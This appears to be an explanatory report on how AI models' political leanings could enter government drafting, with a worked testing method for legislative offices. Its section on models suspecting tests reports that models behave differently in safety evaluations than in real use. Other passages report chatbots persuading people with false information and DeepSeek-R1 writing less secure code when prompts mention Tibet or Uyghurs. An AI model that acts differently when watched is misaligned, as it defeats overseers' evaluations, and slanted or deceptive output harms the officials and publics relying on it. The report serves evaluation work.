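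Reviewers sometimes miss chatbot text that a simple proofread would catch. Wilkins reports that a Florida congresswoman used Claude to work on language for the annual defence bill and accidentally pasted the chatbot's advice into the public record.

### Model-written text at Westminster

The most direct report of a foreign model's text becoming law comes from Britain. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman article published in April, reports that an act of parliament contains text written by a language model. The source is an unnamed official involved in introducing AI to government. When the official's colleagues read in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to write laws with AI, they joked that Britain had already done it, but decided not to announce it.

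Dunn does not name the act or the model, or describe the passage. The model was probably American, given the tools that British departments use, but Dunn does not confirm this. The passage could be a few words in a definition or a whole regulatory scheme, and only a scheme would be likely to contain many policy choices.

Within days of the article, parliamentary questions asked several departments whether they had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the past 12 months. The replies differed:

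- HM Treasury (2026) does not use AI to draft legislation, but its officials use it when preparing policy drafts.
- The Ministry of Justice (2026) uses it for tasks such as brainstorming and clarifying drafting, and tells officials to cross-check the output.
- The Department for Business and Trade (2026) uses it for initial drafts, summaries and research, and requires a person to review or approve the output.
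- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) replied that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation or policy, which leaves open what its officials had done.
- The Cabinet Office (2026), which includes the government's drafting office, said in May that AI can assist with drafting. Officials most often use it to check and critique drafts, and a lead human drafter remains responsible.

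None of these answers contradicts Dunn's source. The questions covered only the period since spring 2025, and the officials were joking on 20 April that year about being first, so the passage could predate that period. The Cabinet Office's answer is compatible with model-written text but doesn't confirm that any exists.

It would be hard to tell from the records how much of a model's leaning survives human review. Staff who help backbench MPs draft bills and amendments have access to Microsoft's Copilot, but nobody records whether or when they use it, according to the House of Commons Commission's *Legislative Drafting* (2026). Without the prompt and the first output, a reviewer cannot tell which choices came from the model or how many of them a human changed. A leaning might also affect a budget without adding any text to a statute. Dunn reports that the government used AI to analyse departments'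 bids for money in its 2025 Spending Review.

Imported habits are easier to see in speeches. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, told Dunn about a three-hour debate in which speech after speech contained the same stock phrases. One was "I rise to speak", which ChatGPT includes in political speeches because members of the US Congress use it. Every MP who said it could have removed it. The phrase is a convention rather than a policy, and a single debate cannot show how much of its use is due to chatbots. Still, if MPs leave in a foreign phrase that their colleagues can hear, they may be less likely to notice a foreign assumption about who should appoint a regulator.

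A study of Westminster motions found that about 15% of those it examined from the 2026 parliamentary year contained some AI-assisted text, up from about 3.5% in 2022, according to *Calls for greater transparency*. To build the detector, researchers took 1,400 British motions written by people between 2014 and 2020. They had a chatbot summarise each one and write a new motion from the summary, as Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* explains. ChatGPT appeared only in late November 2022, so much of the 3.5% may be false alarms, and the true figure for 2026 could be a few points lower, but false alarms would not explain so large an increase. The detector identifies a style of writing, so it cannot show whether the model influenced what an MP asked for.

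### Experiments with slanted models

To tell whether a model changed people's choices, researchers need a comparison group that used a neutral model or none. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a government decision, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to play a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot and could then revise it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer as a radical Democrat, a radical Republican or a neutral citizen.

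After only about five exchanges on average, supporters of both parties tended to move their budgets towards the chatbot's position, even when it opposed their own. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

The instructions made these chatbots much more partisan than an ordinary model, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its likely size in a ministry.

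Aldahoul and colleagues, who compared models' votes with those of American politicians, also tested persuasion in a more ordinary setting by randomly assigning voters to discuss political issues with a chatbot in conversations meant to provide information. These voters were up to five percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference, though the usual effect was smaller. Familiarity with language models, news consumption and interest in politics did not protect people, which suggests that a ministry should not rely on the weak relationship with AI knowledge found in the budget experiment.

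Effects can be larger when a model is trying to persuade. Dunn cites a study led by Kobi Hackenburg in which nearly 80,000 British people talked to chatbots about politics. The chatbots were persuasive and sometimes used false information. Hackenburg told Dunn that conversation is known to persuade people much better than a fixed message. On that evidence, an official who debates a bill with a chatbot for an hour may be influenced more than one who reads a single draft.

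Writing with a model is closer to drafting than talking with one or reading its output is. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it to argue for one side. Another 500 people rated the opinions in the posts.

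People who wrote with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to produce a passage that agreed with its opinion. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to hold that opinion, and most had not noticed the assistant's bias. Haste does not fully explain the result, because the assistant still heavily influenced the posts of participants who spent several minutes writing them. Longer sessions in Kingsland might therefore have helped less than one would expect.

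A model's effect on the text of a law matters more to a drafting office than its effect on drafters' opinions. A drafter may prefer one kind of regulator and still write a law that creates another, because the minister decides. But when the minister has not decided, the model's suggested wording may be the only option anyone considers.

### Whether warnings help

Telling ministry staff that a model has leanings may not protect them from its influence. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. People again wrote about public issues with a biased assistant, and their attitudes moved towards its position. Warning them about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not reverse it. The information in the suggestions could explain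 only part of the effect, so something about writing with the assistant seems to have mattered too.

Labels on finished text have been no more successful. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everybody who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

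These results count against relying on a general warning, but disclosure may still be useful. A legislator who knows that a model wrote a clause can ask for the prompt, look at alternatives or send the clause back, which participants in these experiments could not do. A specific warning, such as "the model chose a 72-hour deadline, and your brief did not mention one", might also work better because it would direct a reviewer to the choice instead of the model's reputation. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of warning.

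### Studies of officials

Most research on officials has studied tasks other than reviewing draft law. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that officials do not give a machine special authority, but it does not show that they resist its advice. That last experiment also took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which had probably made the civil servants more careful. A numerical prediction is also much easier to question than forty pages of draft law.

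In one large field experiment, described in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and the rest by a language model. The legislators were only slightly less likely to answer the model's emails. They evidently did not filter out much machine-written text in 2020, when it was clumsier than it is now, but legislators can answer an email without changing their policies.

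No published experiment seems to have given professional legislative drafters a slanted draft and measured how much of the slant they left in. Drafters may be swayed less than the members of the public studied so far, because they have legal training, work on a text for weeks and answer to a department that may have firm views. They may also be swayed more, because participants in those experiments often had their own opinions about welfare or the death penalty, while few officials have a strong view on how many hours a company should get to report a data leak.

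A drafting office could settle the matter with its own staff by giving one group the brief for the data protection bill and no model, and a second group the same brief with a model's draft to revise. Counting the options chosen in both groups' finished bills and in the model's unedited drafts would give the three quantities needed to calculate the surviving share. A third group could write down its answer to each choice point before opening the model's draft. If that group's bills looked like those of the drafters who worked without a model, deciding before reading the draft would matter more than the time spent on review.

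## How a government can test a model before drafting with it

A drafting office can test a foreign model for policy leanings through the same account its staff would use for drafting. It needs some past briefs, a few hundred drafts and people to read them, but not the model's weights, its training data or the developer's help.

Official guidance covers only part of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government testing bodies from ten members including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States, explains how to run automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, and tests that evaluators build themselves. A drafting test is both, so an office has to adapt the advice. The basic procedure has six steps:

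1. Choose past briefs for the kinds of bill the model would draft, and remove anything that reveals how the final Act settled the open questions.
2. List each brief's choice points and the lawful options for each one.
3. Choose a reference, and write down what size of gap would matter.
4. Generate repeated drafts with the settings that drafters will use.
5. Have people record which option each draft takes, without telling them who or what wrote it.
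6. Compare the model's choices with the reference.

The first three steps should come before anyone sees a draft. Any forty-page bill contains something unusual, and a reviewer who starts looking for leanings after reading it will find one. The network therefore recommends preregistration, which means settling the plan in advance. It also recommends a small pilot, whose briefs the office should leave out of the final results.

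### Briefs and options

Real briefs are better than invented ones, because people who write a brief for a test tend to draw attention to the choice being tested. But the model may reproduce the Act that followed a real brief from its training data, as some models may have done with Swiss referendum results. The office should therefore include briefs for some bills that the government abandoned or that parliament passed after the model's release.

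The office's lawyers should compile the list of options from domestic and foreign statutes. If the model compiles it, any option it omits will also be missing from the test. Each option needs a definition that two readers would apply in the same way. For the data protection bill, "independent regulator" could mean that someone other than the minister appoints the regulator's head and that the minister can dismiss the head only for a reason set out in the Act. If many drafts meet only one of these conditions, the office should treat appointment and dismissal as separate choice points.

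The list should also include the ways a draft can leave a choice open. It may omit the point, leave a blank for the official, offer alternative clauses or include a question. These have different effects, because a blank shows the official that there is a choice to make, which an omission would hide.

An option may also never appear in any draft. If none of 20 drafts lets parliament appoint the regulator, the model's true rate for that option could still be as high as 16%. To check whether the model has information about the option, the office can ask it several times to list the ways of appointing a regulator and see which ones are missing. If appointment by parliament appears in the lists but never in the drafts, the model has a preference for other methods, but if it is missing from the lists too, the model may have no information about it.

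### Choosing the reference

Past domestic statutes are the easiest reference to use. The office must decide which ones to include, since statutes on all public bodies from the past thirty years could give a very different figure from statutes on regulators alone from the past ten. Parliament may also have changed the clause during the bill's passage, so bills as introduced are a fairer comparison than Acts as passed if the office wants to know how the model differs from its own drafters.

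The office can answer that question more directly by having its own lawyers write drafts from the same briefs. These drafts are expensive, so there will be few of them. Good lawyers may send a brief back with questions instead of choosing an option, and the office should record this as a result. If the lawyers ask who should appoint the regulator and the model picks someone without asking, that difference may matter more than which option the model picks.

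Stated government policy is a third possible reference, suited to an office that wants to know how often the model departs from a policy the brief didn't mention. Lucau and Voicu used a similar standard in their Romanian study when they compared models' reasons for bills with the official ones. However, agreement with the current government is not evidence of balance, and the reference will change after an election.

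### Generating the drafts

The office should use the system prompt, document library and search settings that its drafters will have, and ask for a whole bill. Asking only for the clause on appointments would save money, but it would signal that appointments are important. The office should also keep the normal setting for randomness, because setting it to zero hides variation that drafters will encounter. The network warns that some variation remains even at zero.

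Each brief needs several wordings. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested how strongly models follow a pre-filled choice in two games about cooperation. Models followed that choice less when the prompt permitted them to use it and more when the prompt instructed them to. The wording mattered more than the choice of model. These games are far from legislation, but drafting offices often attach a precedent to a brief, and "you may use the attached Act" could easily produce a different bill from "use the attached Act". Five drafts from each of four wordings would be better than 20 drafts from one wording.

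A drafting office should also check for failed runs. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) collected 148,302 Swedish texts from six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They later found that 1,952 replies were blank, though their software had recorded them as complete. DeepSeek produced 1,720 of these, nearly all after it reached the length limit. A bill is much longer than the essays and speeches in that study, so the office should set a generous limit and look for drafts that stop early. It should count refusals separately from technical failures and report them for each version of the brief.

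### Coding without knowing the author

Coders should not know which model wrote a draft, which version of the brief it came from or what result their colleagues expect. Wang and Suresh hid the models' names from their coders. A drafting office can also mix in clauses from the reference statutes, with titles removed and the layout made uniform. Its own lawyers may recognise those clauses, so coders from another department or a law school would be safer.

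The test should also leave out party names. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which human coders labelled Austrian political statements. The coders were more likely to label a statement positive when it included the Greens' name and negative when it included the far-right FPÖ's.

A second person should code a sample that includes every model and every version of the brief. Raw agreement between the two coders can be misleading when nearly all drafts contain the same option. Suppose each coder marks 17 of 20 drafts as creating an independent regulator, and they agree on 18. Agreement is 90%, but two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. The office should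 examine the two disagreements, since they may reveal a vague definition. If it rewrites the definition, it has to recode all the drafts, not just those two.

### The data protection bill in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An office generates 20 drafts of the data protection bill, and 17 of them (85%) create an independent regulator, while 40% of the state's own comparable statutes do. The gap is 45 percentage points.

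Twenty drafts are only a sample of what the model would write from this brief, so the office needs a range for the true share. The simplest method gives 69% to 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If p is the observed share, n the number of drafts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.794

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.154

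The interval runs from 0.794 − 0.154 to 0.794 + 0.154, or about 64% to 95%. The reference figure of 40% lies well below it. If the office only wants to know whether the model departs from those particular statutes on this brief, this is fairly good evidence that it does.

If the statutes are treated as a sample of how the state generally legislates, the reference is also uncertain. A small state may have created only ten comparable regulators, four of them independent. The Wilson interval for four out of ten is 17% to 69%, which overlaps with the model's interval. Combining the two intervals with Newcombe's standard method puts the gap between 9 and 70 percentage points. The model probably favours independent regulators more than past legislatures did, but the office cannot say by how much. The office should also recalculate the gap with a different but reasonable choice of statutes, to check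 whether the finding depends on that choice. Leaving out two old Acts, for example, might halve the gap.

### Why one brief is not enough

More drafts from the same brief would narrow the model's interval but wouldn't show how it handles other bills. In another invented example, the office tests five briefs, each for a bill that creates a regulator.

| Brief | Drafts with an independent regulator, out of 20 |
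|---|---|
| Data protection | 17 |
| Police complaints | 16 |
| Gambling | 14 |
| Energy prices | 9 |
| Food safety | 4 |

Of the 100 drafts, 60 create an independent regulator. Drafts from the same brief resemble each other, so the office can treat each brief's share as a single observation. This gives an average of 60% with an interval of 26% to 94%, which easily includes the 40% reference. Treating the drafts as 100 separate observations would give a Wilson interval of 50% to 69% and make the model seem to lean towards independence. On this evidence, the model favours an independent regulator for data protection, but its general tendency is unknown.

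Ten briefs with the same spread would reduce the margin of error from about 34 points either way to about 19. Doubling the drafts per brief would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between briefs.

NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in a 2026 report on statistics for AI tests. A model's result on the tested items can differ from its result on such items in general, and the two can need different calculations, as ExecutiveGov explains. NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from individual questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* similarly argues that researchers should treat a model's political answers as random and separate the sources of variation. An office with a statistician could use these methods, but averaging by brief already avoids the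 worst mistake.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A bill has many choice points, and some will show a gap by luck. If an office tests 20 independent choice points and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model has no leanings.

Two common corrections start with a p-value for each choice point, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. An exact test gives about 0.03 for 17 of 20 drafts against 4 of 10 statutes. The other p-values in the table are invented.

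| Choice point | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadline | 0.002 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Right to sue | 0.02 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Independent regulator | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Exemption for the state | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its limit, so only the deadline counts as a finding. It limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method accepts the largest p-value within its limit and all smaller ones, which gives three findings here. It allows more errors but limits the expected proportion of false findings to 5%.

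The choice between Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg depends on what the office will do with the result. If it only wants a list of clauses for reviewers to check, Benjamini-Hochberg is more useful, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read. A government should use Holm before it rejects a supplier or publicly accuses a model of bias. A striking result may no longer be significant after the correction. All six models studied by Bruinsma and colleagues wrote texts closest to the position of Sweden's Social Democrats, but after a Holm correction no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

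### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing a model's drafts with a reference can show that the model leans, and paired-prompt tests show what changes the leaning. The office should code both sets of drafts together.

| What changes | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Prompt language, with the country named | The model recommends different policies in different languages |
| Named country | The model treats countries differently, sometimes for good legal reasons |
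| Governing party | The model fits the policy to the presumed politics of its user |
| Model | One candidate leans more than another, though both may lean |
| Whether the brief is silent or explicit | An instruction changes the clause |

Two sets of drafts will never match exactly, so each test needs a control. When Abboud and colleagues tested the effect of swapping countries, they also compared prompts that differed only in the wording of the first sentence, and this alone produced considerable inconsistency. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added 1.24 points to the inconsistency on their 15-point scale, and swapping fictional or uncontested countries added 0.57. A drafting office can also use a harmless rewording as its control.

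With 20 drafts of each version, an office can detect only large effects, so finding no difference would rule out a drastic change but not a moderate one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 70%, it would need about 120 drafts of each version, and more if it spreads them across varied briefs.

When two features change together, testers should compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. Suppose 85% of drafts in English for the office's own country create an independent regulator. Switching to the national language lowers this by 10 points, and naming a neighbouring country lowers it by 15. If the two effects simply add, about 60% of drafts in the national language for the neighbour should create one, and only a clear departure from 60% shows that language and country interact. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tests a different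 rule, in which auditors flag any combination that has a larger effect than either feature alone. In artificial data with no interactions, this rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 out of 738 combinations.

#### Language and translation

Testing whether a model drafts differently when prompted in another language requires an accurate translation of the brief. A second translator should translate it back into the original language, and a lawyer should check that the translation leaves the same choices to the model as the original. For instance, a word that means "autonomous" in one language might suggest "independent of the minister" in another, which would settle a choice that the test is meant to leave open.

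Official translations, which Barmettler used for the Swiss ballots, reduce this risk where they exist. As another safeguard, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used 11 paraphrases of each statement in each of 14 languages. If a model's answers vary as much between paraphrases in one language as they do between languages, wording could explain the gap between languages. Coders should read each draft in its original language, because a machine translation can turn "may" into "must".

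#### The governing party

The party test adds a line such as "the government is led by the Conservative Party" and leaves the instructions unchanged. The test matters because a model's answers can shift toward the politics of the person asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found. The models they tested also shifted, though less, when the questioner claimed to work for a think tank associated with one side of American politics. Their answers changed little when the questioner was described as a university researcher who audits AI.

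The name of a ministry or minister could have a similar effect. The office should therefore run its main test with the letterhead and job titles that appear in real briefs. A government may welcome a model that adapts to its programme, but officials should know when it does, because nobody will have told it to.

#### Silent and explicit briefs

The last row of the table is the most useful in practice because it shows whether better briefs can solve the problem. Suppose the office adds one sentence to the data protection brief: "The minister appoints the head of the regulator." If all 20 drafts comply, the model still has a leaning, but the office can easily control it with explicit instructions. If six drafts add a selection panel whose choice binds the minister, they appear to follow the instruction but take the decision away from the minister. Coders should therefore check the provisions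 on dismissal, funding and reporting duties as well as the appointment clause.

The Swedish study suggests that models usually follow clear instructions. Bruinsma and colleagues asked models for texts on 107 policy proposals in 77 formats, such as speeches and policy briefs. Depending on the model, 83–93% of responses complied when asked to argue for a proposal, compared with 97–99% when asked to argue against one. Another model classified the texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones. Arguing for a proposal is also simpler than following an instruction consistently throughout a bill.

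The study also shows how hard it is to write a neutral request. One of its prompts asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already favors adoption. With such prompts, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. An office should have somebody outside the project read its silent briefs and mark any phrase that suggests an answer.

A government should also test whether the model follows instructions to draft for opposing policy positions. *POW* (2025) measured both the position a model takes by default and the range of positions it will express when given a political role. DeepSeek-R1 would express only about 1% of the positions on the study's map. A model with such a narrow range might follow an instruction close to its default position but fail to follow the opposite one.

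### Testing how a model assesses a bill

Many offices will use a model to criticise bills before they let it write one. To test a model in this role, the office gives it the same bill several times, changing only the sponsor or the country, and asks for its main objections. Coders then record which clauses it criticises, how serious it rates each problem and whether it recommends changes. One version should name no sponsor, and the office should run every version several times to see how much the criticism varies by chance.

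Chen and colleagues attributed the same motion to each party in turn, and *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* applied the same method to 200 political statements. The method suits this test because each text serves as its own control. A parliament could use it with old amendments.

A model's agreement with a text can also depend on the author's stated nationality. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political subjects. With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the same texts to "a person from China". It fell most in the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, by about six points overall and 24 on international relations.

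DeepSeek scored a text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was described as being from China. The reason it gave was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The score depended partly on whether the text suited its supposed author. A model might also mark down a bill with an unexpected sponsor, such as a tax cut from a socialist party.

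Results are harder to interpret when the test changes the country named in the prompt, because the same clause can be lawful in one country and unconstitutional in another. The office can state the same relevant constitutional rules in every prompt, or ask about matters that don't depend on the country, such as whether two clauses contradict each other. If the model's criticism still changes, the country's name is probably the cause.

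### Using a model to code the drafts

A model judge can code hundreds of drafts in minutes, but it has biases of its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several found in earlier studies. Judges may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, its greater length or its tone, and they tend to prefer their own output to that of other models. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), general-purpose models' accuracy differed by 8–24% depending on whether the measure took the order of the answers into account. That study was about computer code, and the effect could be larger or smaller for legal texts.

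The office can design the task to leave less room for these biases. It can give the judge one draft at a time, ask it to quote the clause on appointments and have it pick an option from the lawyers' list, rather than ask which draft has the better regulator. A person can check a quotation in seconds. If the judge has to compare texts, such as two sets of criticisms, the office should run the comparison with the texts in both orders. It should also hide which model wrote each text and use a judge from a different developer.

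Abboud and colleagues took most of these precautions. On a random sample, their judge agreed with two human annotators at a weighted kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the annotators. A second judge gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on the 15-point scale. An office can therefore compare scores only if the same judge gave all of them, including those for the reference statutes.

Adding more model judges does not remove a bias they share. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which used models to code historical episodes, points out that models trained on similar text can agree on a wrong answer. If every model treats a European-style data protection authority as independent by definition, three judges will all miscode a draft that lets the minister dismiss the authority's head. Wang and Suresh avoided model judges because they feared that a judge's own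 assumptions about jurisdiction would affect the labels. People should code a random sample of the drafts in each language, and code all the drafts if their labels often differ from the judge's.

### What a small office could afford

A modest version of the test uses ten briefs. The model writes ten drafts from each brief with the choice left open, ten in a second language, and ten with an explicit instruction, for a total of 300 drafts. A forty-page bill of 20,000 words is roughly 27,000 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, the drafts would cost about $160, or a few times that if the model reasons at length before it writes.

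Staff time costs much more. If coding the four choice points takes ten minutes per draft, one person needs 50 hours, and a second coder who checks a fifth of the drafts needs another ten hours. An office that cannot spare that much time could begin with the 100 open drafts, which would take about 17 hours, and test explicit instructions only where it finds a gap. If it has to cut further, it should use fewer drafts per brief before it drops any briefs.

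Free software can handle the repetition. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, sends prompts to models, scores the answers and logs every run. It comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, but an office would need to enter its own briefs and options. Users can set the number of repetitions and a cost limit, but they need some knowledge of the programming language Python. The international network also names Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. An office without a programmer could paste briefs into the chat window and record the results in a spreadsheet, as long as it starts a new conversation each time and turns off any memory of earlier ones.

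### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model in one configuration. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded their collection dates and exact model identifiers because some of the names they used could later point to a different model. The network warns that companies hosting the same model may run it differently, so the office should also record the provider and all settings. It should keep every prompt and draft as well.

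The office should retest whenever the model version, system prompt or document library changes. It can repeat a fixed set of briefs and compare the new drafts with the old ones, mixing them together so that coders do not know which are new. It should keep the briefs private, because a developer could otherwise train on them, deliberately or not. A small change may be due to chance. If the number of drafts with an independent regulator fell from 17 out of 20 to 12, for example, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

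An office that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the same version for years and retest only when it changes something. The reference it tests against will still become outdated as parliament passes new laws. The model may also have leanings that appear only under conditions the test did not include.

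## Leanings that ordinary tests miss

A drafting test can miss a leaning that appears only on subjects the test does not cover, or only when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Drafters may also use a different version of the model from the one tested, or a search tool that brings in slanted documents. Researchers have found evidence of each problem, though mostly in tasks other than drafting.

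### Words that change unrelated work

The clearest example of a leaning tied to certain subjects is the coding test that CEIAS cited, because a flaw in code is easier to identify than a policy preference. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, changing only a phrase about the customer in the system prompt, such as one describing an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, including one with no added phrase, producing 250 programs per version. A model judge rated the programs' security and was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code on a sample that a person had also rated.

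With no added phrase, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. With the Tibetan control system, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities, or about 20 more programs out of 250. That result alone is not strong evidence, because if the programs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and 120 comparisons would produce three or four such gaps even if the phrases had no effect. It is more convincing that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

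In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a complete web application in a prompt about Uyghurs. The result had a sign-up form and an administration panel and appeared to work, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws. A bill could similarly create a complaints body with a chair, a budget and an annual report, but no power to demand documents. An office could check for this by requesting the same complaints body several times, changing only the region or minority it would serve.

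It is hard to know which words to try. If a leaning affects one in 50 of the subjects on which a state legislates, ten randomly chosen briefs would miss all of the affected subjects 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and the office would need 149 briefs for a 95% chance of including at least one. It would do better to list the groups, regions and disputes mentioned in its own laws and test those. Instructions extracted from a model can add to the list. CEPA reports that researchers got a Qwen model to disclose instructions to keep answers about China positive and to stay neutral about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. Models can invent such instructions, so these are better used as leads than as proof.

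### When the model suspects a test

Recent models often say they suspect they are being tested, according to *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones in this respect within a few months.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen, who published their work with OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, improving them when the description was correct and worsening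 them when it was wrong.

Other evidence shows how often awareness of a test affects a model's choices, but not in which direction. Anthropic found internal signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how those choices changed.

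These were safety tests, so they don't show how a model would treat a drafting brief. But a model that inferred the office was checking for political balance might offer alternative clauses where it would normally pick one. A model could plausibly infer this, since the models that Törnberg and Schimmel questioned usually inferred that a researcher or pollster was asking. Using real briefs with their usual attachments should make that inference less likely.

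The best check is to compare the test with ordinary work, as Hsu and Arnesen did. An office that keeps its staff's prompts and first drafts can code the choice points in those too. If 85% of the test drafts created an independent regulator but only half of the real drafts of similar bills did, the office should trust the figure from the real drafts and find out how the test differed.

### The version that drafters use

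CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights directly because DeepSeek's app and online service might add their own filters. That was the right choice for studying the model, but a ministry that plans to use the app needs to test the app itself.

CrowdStrike also tested a distilled version of R1, a smaller model trained on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme. A ministry might approve the full model after testing it online, then install the distilled version because it fits on local servers. It would then know little about the biases of the model its drafters use.

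Some behaviour may come from a product rather than the model inside it. Dunn found that a Google search for "Biden dementia" produced an AI summary while one for "Trump dementia" produced none, though such results vary. If a rule in the search product caused the difference, testing the underlying model would not reveal it.

A buyer may not know which model a product contains. According to CEPA, developers have built roughly 2,800 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, including a Brazilian legal research platform. A legislature that doesn't know the original model behind such a product can still test the product's drafts, but it cannot look up the problems other people have found in that model.

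### Slanted sources

Web search can bring slanted documents into a draft whatever the model's own leanings. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, measured how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. The institute, which studies extremism and disinformation, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages, producing 300 responses. Five questions were neutral, five were leading, and five demanded material to support a fixed pro-Russian view.

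About 18% of the chatbots' responses cited a source linked to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a website tied to Russian intelligence. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for leading ones and 24% for those that demanded supporting material. Each figure rests on only five questions, repeated across languages and chatbots, so the gap between 11% and 18% could easily be chance. A chatbot can also cite a source without endorsing it, and the last group of questions practically asked for such sources. A drafting office would normally ask neutral questions, so 11% is the relevant figure for its work.

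In three languages, ChatGPT listed an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes beside verified sources. It cited a copy republished by an Azerbaijani website, so an official who checked only the website's name would not have known that the article came from RT.

Dunn mentions these findings while explaining how a state could fill the web with pages meant to influence chatbots, but the investigation doesn't establish that this happened. Maristany de las Casas writes that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether such seeding occurs on a large scale. Only two of the links came from the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation that earlier researchers had found in many chatbot answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation reflect gaps in the available information, not manipulation.

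If gaps in the available sources are the main cause, small states have more reason to worry about what models find on their own law than about Russian propaganda. There may be only a handful of web pages on how a small country appoints its regulators, and the most detailed could be a template bill written by an industry group. A search tool would find that bill even if nobody had tried to influence the language model.

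An office can identify this problem by running the same briefs with web search on, with it off, and with a fixed library of documents, and by recording the sources behind each draft. If most drafts exempt small companies from data protection law only when search is on, the retrieved documents are the likely cause. Results from the fixed library will also still hold after the web changes.

### What open weights add

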